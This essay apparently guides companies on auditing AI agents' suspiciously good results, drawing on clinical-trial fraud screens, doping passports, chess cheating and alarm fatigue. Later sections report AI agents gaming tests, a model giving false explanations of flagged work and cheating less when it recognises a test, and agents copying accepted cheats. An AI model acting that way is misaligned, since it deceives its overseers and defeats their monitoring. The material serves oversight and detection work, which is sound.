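Recomputing a result takes longer, because the auditor has to trace it back to its source. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) gives the usual order, in which the auditor confirms that the raw data are right, then that the file used for the analysis comes from them, then that the analysis is suitable. The company needs its own copy of the raw data and software that the agent couldn't change, because if the agent altered the data, rerunning the analysis on the altered file will only reproduce the fake result.

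A large screen of clinical trials shows how much this kind of work can add to a flag. Trials assign patients to treatments at random, so before treatment starts the groups should differ in age, weight and so on only by chance. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), the British anaesthetist John Carlisle used this fact to screen 5,087 trials. For each trial, he calculated a p-value for each starting characteristic and combined these into one. The combined value falls near one end of the scale if the groups were suspiciously alike and near the other if they were suspiciously different.

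A threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged 8 of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted and 82 of the other 5,015, a likelihood ratio of about 7. But seven of the eight flagged retractions were Yoshitaka Fujii's, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well the screen would catch anyone else. Journals retracted more than 160 of Fujii's papers after Carlisle analysed his trials in 2012, according to KAZU's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits* (2018).

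Carlisle marked 11 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s 934 trials as suspicious, and the journal followed up on all 11. KQED's *Science Says* reports that the journal contacted the researchers and resolved ten of the cases within a week. Carlisle was wrong about five of them. In the other five, the researchers had confused the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. In a group of 100 people, the standard error is ten times smaller, so labelling it as the standard deviation makes an ordinary difference between groups look ten times too large.

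The eleventh case was PREDIMED, a famous Spanish trial that had found about 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people on a Mediterranean diet. Miguel Ángel Martínez González, the lead researcher, audited the trial's records and soon found problems. The second member of a household to join got the same diet as the first. At one of the 11 sites, the investigator had given a whole village the same diet and hadn't told the rest of the team. Another site had used its randomisation table inconsistently. *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source, reports that known or suspected problems affected 1,588 of the 7,447 participants, or 21%.

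Some of this came from a badly laid-out paper table. Yelland, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* that the table had separate columns for different ages and sexes. Some sites correctly used every entry in each column, while others thought each row was for one person and skipped its remaining entries.

The journal's editor saw no sign of fraud. In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version, which found a similar benefit after leaving out the 1,588 participants but dropped the claim that the diet had caused it. Bastian (2018), in *A Mediterranean diet trial’s retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*, remained unconvinced. Of the three outcomes the trial combined, only strokes showed a statistically significant difference, and the researchers provided no protocol for the new analysis, so readers can't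 tell whether they reported only some of their analyses. The audit revealed what had gone wrong but didn't settle how much the diet helps.

### What critics found wrong with the screen

The main objection to Carlisle's method is that it treats a trial's starting characteristics as independent, when they are often correlated. Taller people, for example, tend to be heavier. As with repeated runs of one task, correlation makes the combined result vary more than the method assumes. With seven characteristics and an average correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and a trial with honest data lands in each 5% tail about 13% of the time.

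Critics also pointed to rounded figures, mix-ups like those at the *New England Journal*, and trials that report so few characteristics that one wrong number decides the outcome. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, tested several of these objections on 568 trials from February 2022. They found 26.2% of the trials in the two extreme tails, where chance would put 10%. Mix-ups between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of the extreme cases. Rounding made no significant difference, and trials with few characteristics had fewer extreme values than the rest.

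Correlation mattered more, especially for groups that were too alike. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* notes that people who fabricate trials tend to make their groups very similar so that reviewers won't worry. In Klang and Olsson's sample, 7.9% of trials had groups that were too similar, compared with the expected 5%. If the characteristics had a correlation of 0.4, the figure would be only 3.3%. Much of the apparent evidence of fabrication therefore depends on a correlation that nobody can measure without the raw data. Trials with groups that were too different remained more common than expected at every correlation Klang and Olsson tried.

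Klang and Olsson still recommend using the screen to choose trials for closer study. That seems right, if someone does the closer study. *JAMA*, another leading medical journal, had 518 trials in Carlisle's analysis and told reporters that it had done no systematic review.

### Expert review and computer-checked proofs

Experts can work out why a result looks the way it does, which the quicker checks can't. People recognised the fixed loops as normal practice and the printed decimals as harmless. But experts are slow, and they can reject good work because the method is new to them. The company should mix a few unflagged results in with the flagged ones and not say which are which, so that the flag doesn't sway the expert. If an expert rejects a result, the report should name the step that fails. If the expert doesn't believe the result but can't name a failed step, the company should ask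 a second expert.

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Whether the proof passes depends only on whether it is valid, however surprising the theorem is and however many times the agent failed before finding the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Checking all 325 or so of those takes little effort, so nobody needs to decide which results look too good. The other 400 or so still need human readers, who have to choose where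 to start.

A complete computer check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement might be weaker than the theorem in the title or contain a wrong sign. An expert still has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. An honest agent's proof can also fail the check because the agent left a gap when translating it into code, so a failure doesn't show that the theorem is false.

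A company can use break-even costs to decide whether it still needs a threshold. With the original trigger, about 0.1% of unflagged results were spurious. If missing one costs $5,000, a check that catches them all is worth about $5 per unflagged result. If the check costs less than that, the company should run it on every result and drop the trigger.

### Recording the outcome and limiting the delay

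The company should record one of four outcomes for every flag it follows up.

| Outcome | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The result holds, and the agent got it by permitted means | The program that matched its decimals to the tests |
| Error | The result doesn't hold, because of a mistake by the agent or a fault in the test | The inaccurate variance formula |
| Cheating | The auditor can name an action that got around the task or the test | The ReLU program that did no work |
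| Undetermined | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | A flagged trial whose raw data nobody has examined |

The company should also record separately whether the result held up. The agent that cheated by editing its test program still submitted a correct solution, and something similar was true of some Garfield students. With only one label, the company would have to throw away good work or overlook bad conduct.

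Auditors need "undetermined" as a possible verdict, though they may want to avoid using it. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that published data can reveal a problem but only an investigation can tell honest error from fraud. Suppose the company follows up 50 flags and finds 30 genuine results, 6 errors, 4 cases of cheating and 10 it can't resolve. Between 20% and 40% of the flagged results were then spurious, depending on the unresolved cases. Leaving those cases out would give 25%, which looks more precise than it is.

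All of this takes time, and honest work has to wait. If the delay costs *D* for each genuine result, an audit pays only when the probability that the result is spurious is above

(*C* + *D*) / (*sL* + *D*)

where *C* is again the cost of the audit, *s* the chance that it catches a fake and *L* the loss from a miss. With a $500 audit, an 80% chance of catching a fake, a $5,000 loss and $500 of delay, the break-even probability rises from 12.5% to 22%. The original trigger's flags, at 15%, would no longer be worth a full audit.

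A quick first check reduces the delay as well as the bill. After the agents improved, the trigger flagged 3,960 genuine results a month. Holding all of them for a full audit would cost almost $2 million in delay. If the $20 recheck clears 95% of them the same day, only 198 have to wait, and the delay costs $99,000.

The delay also hurt some people at Garfield. Leticia Rodriguez was the only one of the ten students who had solved the suspicious question differently, and she got it right. She earned the top score on both exams, but the wait for her score led to a bad start at Princeton, and she later transferred to another university.

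Checking a whole group because of a few suspects also burdens people who may have done nothing wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *50 Students, Parents Boycott Retest for Invalidated Exam* describes a biology exam at another California school where seven of 79 students were caught cheating. The testing organisation cancelled everyone's scores, so the other 72 had to choose between a retest and no score. A company does the same thing when it holds back all of an agent's work because of one flag. It should hold only the work that could share the fault, set a deadline for each check, and meanwhile allow uses that it can reverse. For example, a flagged sales forecast can go into a draft budget while the auditors check it, but a flagged change to the payment system should wait until the check is done.

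## Updating the baseline without accepting fakes as normal

Baselines go out of date quickly when agents improve. On the 30 tasks of mixed length, an honest agent's chance of a perfect record rose from almost zero to more than a quarter in a year. A company that keeps last year's baseline will flag every better model. Recalculating the baseline from recently accepted work would correct for this improvement, but it also adds the fakes that nobody caught to the baseline.

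### How undetected fakes switch off a trigger

Suppose the company sets its threshold each quarter at the 99th percentile of the scores it accepted in the previous quarter, and audits any result that scores above it. It accepts about 30,000 results a quarter, so the threshold is roughly the 300th-highest score. If more than 300 of the accepted results are undetected fakes with a score of 100, the next threshold will be 100. No score can exceed that, so the threshold will no longer trigger any audits.

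It can happen with far fewer fakes, because honest perfect scores count towards the same 1%. In the table, 300 of each quarter's 30,000 results are fakes that score 100. While the threshold is below 100, the company audits all 300 fakes and catches 80% of them.

| Quarter | Genuine work scoring 100 | Threshold | Fakes accepted | Share of accepted work scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | below 100 | 60 | 0.7% |
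| 2 | 0.9% | below 100 | 60 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 100 | 300 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 100 | 300 | 1.5% |

A small genuine improvement in the second quarter pushed the share of perfect scores past 1%, which switched off the trigger for the third quarter. In the fourth quarter the company gave its agents harder work, and genuine perfect scores fell back to their old level. But the trigger stayed off because the company was accepting 240 more fakes a quarter than before.

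The company could also flag scores of exactly 100. In the third quarter that would produce 567 flags, more than half of them correct. But a fake that scored 99 would pass, and a smaller share of the flags would be correct as more honest work reached 100.

Leaving every flagged result out of the baseline makes the threshold too low. If the company discards the top 1% of results each quarter and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the rest, the threshold falls with every update. After seven updates, it flags 7.7% of honest work instead of 1%, even if the agents haven't changed. The company therefore has to return flagged results to the baseline once auditors clear them.

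### Building the baseline from audited work

The safest rule is to add a result to the baseline only after someone has audited it and found it genuine. The company should weight each of these results by the inverse of its chance of being audited, as it did when estimating the base rate. Otherwise flagged results, which are audited more often, will count for too much.

This makes the baseline much smaller. With 300 random audits a month, the company has about 900 results a quarter to estimate the 99th percentile from, and only nine lie above it. The true false-positive rate of the resulting threshold could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or between 45 and 175 false flags a month. Using a full year of audits would narrow the range, but the oldest results would come from weaker agents.

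Even audited work can contain fakes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor behind them may miss some cases. If auditors catch only 42% of fakes, as the weaker AI auditor did on large repair tasks, undetected fakes will make up more than 1% of the baseline once about 1.7% of all work is fake. The company can calculate the threshold with and without the results that auditors marked "undetermined". If the two thresholds differ much, it should resolve some of those cases before it updates anything.

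### Reference tasks and new model versions

A frozen set of reference tasks lets the company measure improvement separately from its live work. The company closes the loopholes it knows of, checks the answers carefully and runs every new model on the same set. Suppose a new model raises the average reference score from 80 to 86, while scores on live work rise from 80 to 92. Better ability explains about half of the live increase. The other 6 points might come from easier assignments, a change in grading or a new way to cheat, so the company should find out why they appeared before including them in the baseline.

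Frozen tasks become less useful over time because the best agents eventually score 100 on all of them and answers leak. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents finding solutions to old software bugs on the internet, in the code's recorded history, or in files left in the test environment. A company therefore needs to run the tasks offline, check the test folder for leaked answers, and add new tasks before the old ones stop being useful. It should run the old and new tasks side by side for a while to compare them.

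Another approach is to restart the baseline whenever the model changes, which guards against judging a new agent by an old one's record. But models change often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Willison, *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and version 5.1 on 1 September (paddo, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, 2026), then announced version 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At ten random audits a day, it would take the company a month of each 10- or 12-week version to collect the first 300 audits.

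A better approach is to keep the old record but give it less weight. Suppose the previous version succeeded on 900 of 1,000 audited tasks and the new one on 57 of its first 60. Combining the records gives an estimated success rate of 90.3%, so the new results barely change the estimate. If the company treats the old record as worth only 20 results, 18 of them successes, the estimate is 75/80, or about 94%.

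A version number also doesn't fully identify what is doing the company's work. paddo reports that when users complained in July that Fable 5 had got worse, the model hadn't changed, but a safety filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that restarts its baseline only when the model's name changes would miss that. The company should log which model answered, if its supplier discloses it, and rerun the reference tasks on a schedule as well as at each release.

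### Detecting slow drift

If scores creep up a little each week and the company updates its baseline each month, no single week looks unusual. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which today's average score lies above the baseline. The chart's value today is

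*C*(today) = max(0, *C*(yesterday) + *z* − 0.5)

and the company investigates when *C* passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day pulls the total back to zero when nothing has changed. If the true average rises by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 10 days to raise the alarm, compared with about 44 days for a rule that waits for a single day three standard deviations above normal. False alarms come about once in 930 days. The comparison has to be with a frozen baseline, since one that moves with the scores would absorb the drift.

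The chart doesn't show whether scores are rising because of better work or more fakes, so the company can keep a second chart of its random audit verdicts. To detect a rise in the base rate from 1% to 3%, this chart adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, for each spurious result and subtracts 0.02 for each genuine one. The total again never goes below zero. With an alarm at 3, three spurious results among 17 audits would set it off, as would four among 72. If the scores drift upwards and the audit chart stays flat, the agents have probably improved.

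### What to require before loosening a threshold

Raising the threshold exempts a band of results from audit, so the company should first audit a random sample from that band. In the earlier example, an audit was worth its $500 cost if a result was more than 12.5% likely to be spurious. If 12.5% of the band were spurious, auditors who catch 80% of fakes would find a problem in 10% of the results they checked. About 30 clean audits, costing $15,000, are enough to show that the rate of detected problems is below 10%. If the auditors find one fake, they need about 47 audits in total, and if they find two, they need about 63.

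The company should also write down its reason for loosening a threshold before it sees the results. If the reason is that the model is better, performance on the reference tasks should support that. If the reason is that auditors keep finding nothing, it is a good one only if they still catch planted fakes. Tightening a threshold can follow a less formal process, because a mistake there wastes audits but doesn't let in fakes.

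### The Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping authorities in sport have used an updating baseline since 2009. Before that, they compared every athlete's blood readings with fixed limits, such as a haematocrit (the share of blood that is red cells) of 50% for men. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, explain that these limits were flawed because about 10% of elite male rowers naturally have a haematocrit above 51%, while athletes who doped could adjust their doses to stay under the limit.

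The Athlete Biological Passport predicts each athlete's next reading from earlier ones. The official software uses Bayesian statistics and allows for sex, age, race, type of sport and time at altitude. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the limits adapt. Suppose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, averages μ = 150 grams per litre across athletes. Athletes' own averages differ with a standard deviation of τ = 8, and one athlete's readings vary with a standard deviation of σ = 5. After *n* readings with an average of *x*, the model predicts a next reading of

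(μ/τ² + *nx*/σ²) / (1/τ² + *n*/σ²)

with a variance of

σ² + 1 / (1/τ² + *n*/σ²)

The table gives the range that should contain 99% of an athlete's honest readings if the earlier ones averaged 140.

| Earlier readings | Expected range for the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 126 to 174 |
| 1 | 126 to 160 |
| 5 | 127 to 155 |
| 20 | 127 to 153 |

A reading of 165 is unremarkable on a first test but well outside the range for an athlete with five readings around 140. The model can narrow the range after so few readings because it uses the usual amount of variation in other athletes. *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring* (Berthelot, Gelein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only the athlete's own record. For five earlier readings with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 5, that test's 99% range is 115 to 165, almost twice as wide as the model's.

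*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, a study of elite cyclists, gives the official thresholds. The software flags a reading that an undoped athlete would produce at most once in 100, or a sequence of up to five readings that such an athlete would produce at most once in 1,000. Three experts then review the athlete's whole record, including illness, altitude training and blood donations, and decide whether it points to doping.

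The experts are essential because clean athletes get flagged too. National Law Review counts 51 valid samples in the case of the tennis player Simona Halep. If each sample had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, an athlete who never doped would have a 40% chance of at least one. Dragčević and colleagues list a scale on which a 99.8% probability means "practically proved doping", but the software's percentage measures how rarely clean athletes have such readings. If 1% of athletes doped and the test caught 91% of them, a flag at the 99% level would be right slightly less than half the time.

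*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete with two haemoglobin readings out of 43 outside his individual limits, one of them after a legal blood donation. It stresses that no reading was outside the normal population range. That is a weak defence, because the passport is meant to detect changes that the population range hides. But the blood donation is the sort of explanation that experts should look for.

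Doping can raise the passport's baseline just as fakes can raise the company's. In the simplified model, an athlete with a natural level of 140 might dope from the start. Five readings averaging 152 would give a range of 138 to 166, so more doping at the same level would look normal. If the athlete then stopped, an ordinary reading of 137 would fall below the range and look suspicious. Likewise, when a company closes a loophole and an agent's scores suddenly drop below the baseline, some of the older results in that baseline were probably fake.

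Berthelot and colleagues also have a test for contamination that is already in the record. It compares every stretch of consecutive readings with the rest of the record and flags the record if any stretch differs too much. On data from 3,936 footballers and 1,683 cyclists, it flagged more than three times as many records as expected by chance for some markers, including ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The test can't distinguish between doping, illness and ordinary causes such as iron supplements, and it doesn't work if the whole record is contaminated, because there are no clean readings for comparison.

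How well the passport works depends on how athletes dope. In the trial reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, it identified 91.3% of the cyclists who took EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cells. The researchers expect a lower figure in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they take them. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review, cites a study in which small repeated doses escaped detection in all ten participants. Wider limits would spare more athletes with naturally unusual readings, but would also make small doses harder to detect, as Dragčević and colleagues point out. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* nevertheless judges the individual limits fairly robust against ordinary influences on the blood.

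Too few tests, at predictable times, weaken the blood passport further. *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* (Bækken, Holden and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 5,516 samples that Norway's anti-doping agency collected from 830 athletes between 2010 and 2019. The blood passport alone did not establish any rule violations. That could mean that the athletes were clean, that testing deterred them from doping, or that the tests missed doping. Of the endurance athletes, 44% gave only one sample, so the model had no personal record to compare it with. Testers collected about 85% of samples between 6 and 9 a.m. or between 6 and 11 p.m.

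The *Athlete Biological Passport Operating Guidelines* (2021) tell agencies to prefer targeted tests to random ones. Targeting should catch more doping per test, but a company that copied this policy would lose the random audits it needs to keep fakes out of its baseline.

### Chess players who improve faster than their ratings

The passport assumes that an athlete's natural level stays roughly constant. Agents' levels change, and so do those of young chess players, whose official ratings often lag behind their actual strength. One of Regan's critics objected that his method would accuse "anyone who is talented and improving".

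Regan's main correction is to judge a performance by the player's rating after the event, which includes the improvement shown in the event. He also adds a margin to the rating. Suppose a junior matches the computer on 142 of 200 moves. If players at the old rating match on 60%, the z-score is about 2.8 after the usual reduction for related moves, high enough for FIDE to use as supporting evidence. If players at the new rating match on 63%, the z-score falls to about 2.1.

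The new rating is higher partly because of the games under suspicion. If the junior cheated, the cheating has raised the standard used to detect it. Regan accepts this to protect honest players, which makes sense when a false accusation can ruin a career. But this approach is too generous for a company deciding whether to spend $500 on an audit. The reference tasks are a better correction because they measure how much an agent has improved without using the results under suspicion.

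The same critic described how a patient cheat could exploit any moving baseline. A player could use a computer to play slightly above their current rating, wait for the rating to rise, and repeat until everyone took them for a prodigy. Regan conceded that publishing a method teaches people how to evade it, but said the point was to make cheating harder. He also hopes to use the fact that a computer set to a weaker level makes different mistakes from a person at that level. Someone would still have to look for that difference, and every rating along the way would seem normal.

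### How people learn to accept warnings

The same thing can happen without a formula. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how engineers first found damage to a seal after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the engineers analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and flights continued. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers came to expect what had once been a warning sign. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that managers followed NASA's rules, rather than broke them, when they launched Challenger.

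Her evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, chosen because it ended in disaster. It doesn't show how often engineers reclassify a strange result and turn out to be right, which must happen all the time. A company with improving agents has to reclassify some strange results. NASA's mistake was to treat a safe landing as evidence that the seals were sound, just as a company may treat the absence of complaints as evidence that a result was genuine.

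Engineers worried about the cold on the night before the launch, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that they had looked for a link with temperature only among flights with seal damage. Those flights alone showed no clear link, but adding the undamaged flights made it obvious. Seals had shown damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. A company that keeps records only of its flags will miss similar patterns.

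Frequent false alarms wear people down faster. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

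Drew's study measured the alarms but not how staff reacted. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in total. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action, and nurses responded more slowly when they had recently had many such alarms. This single-hospital study was observational, so some of the delay may have come from nurses being busy. Some of it may also have been sensible, since responding immediately to an alarm that is 99% likely to need no action takes a nurse away from other patients. After the company's agents improved, its trigger was wrong 98% of the time, so its auditors would also have good reason to slow down.

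### Auditors who rarely find a fake

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task a little like screening luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up sooner on each picture.

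Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were just hasty key presses. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But the effect persists among trained professionals doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a hospital's radiologists, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same X-rays as a separate set in which half showed cancer.

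A company should plant its known fakes sparingly among ordinary flags, because a training exercise full of fakes will make its auditors' detection rate look too high. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again.

Rarity can also push judgments the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warnings and payments for consistency didn't stop this. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. By analogy, auditors who see fewer fakes might start to condemn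 borderline work they would once have passed.

Wolfe's results imply that auditors will miss more fakes as fakes become rare, while Levari's imply that they will make more false accusations. Lyu and colleagues (2021), including both Wolfe and Levari, found that which happens depends largely on feedback. As targets became rarer, people became less willing to call a doubtful item a target when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing when they got no feedback.

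Most auditors seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so false accusations may be the greater danger. The effect could be very different in size for audits than for judging dots, because judging a dot takes a moment, while an audit can take a day and uses written criteria. The company can check for a shift in its auditors' standard by keeping a file of old borderline cases and slipping a few back into the queue each quarter. If auditors now condemn results they used to pass, their standard has moved, and a rise in the reported base rate may come from the auditors rather than the agents.

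### Flags on a model that seemed honest

In November 2026, a tester nearly dismissed correct flags because the new model seemed so much better than the old ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model cheated in about 10% of runs overall and almost never on most tasks, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30% of runs.

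After skimming the flagged runs, peralice thought the automatic graders had bugs, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded reasonable. A closer look showed that the explanations were false. The numbers in them differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. If peralice had "fixed" the graders, the next baseline would have counted those runs as honest. An auditor who suspects a faulty flag should compare the agent's account with its work before changing the trigger.

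peralice then added one line to the instructions for one of the tasks, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it "very tentative", but it fits with Anthropic's own measurements. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, recognising a test seemed to have affected something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much,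 as cheema points out.

If agents cheat less when they recognise a test, reference tasks are still useful, perhaps even more useful, for measuring what agents can honestly do, but they are a poor guide to how often agents cheat on real work. A company that saw a 7% cheating rate on reference tasks and assumed it held everywhere would underestimate cheating nearly fivefold if the true rate were 34%. Only random audits of live work can measure the true rate, because agents can't tell which work will be audited.

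### Agents that copy accepted work

Agents can also learn a standard from what the company accepts. Vaid gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test they could pass only by cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

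The label mattered as well as the code. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. One explanation is that acceptance works like permission, which the label experiments support. Another is that the file shows agents a method that passes, which the copying of rejected cheats supports.

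Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record listed it as accepted. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

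Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was the same kind of programming problem, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, where an agent's team record might contain no cheats.

A company that lets agents read past work has two baselines, one in its statistics and one in the files its agents learn from. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops agents from copying it, but so many agents copied cheats labeled as rejected that the company should move rejected cheats to a store only its auditors can open.
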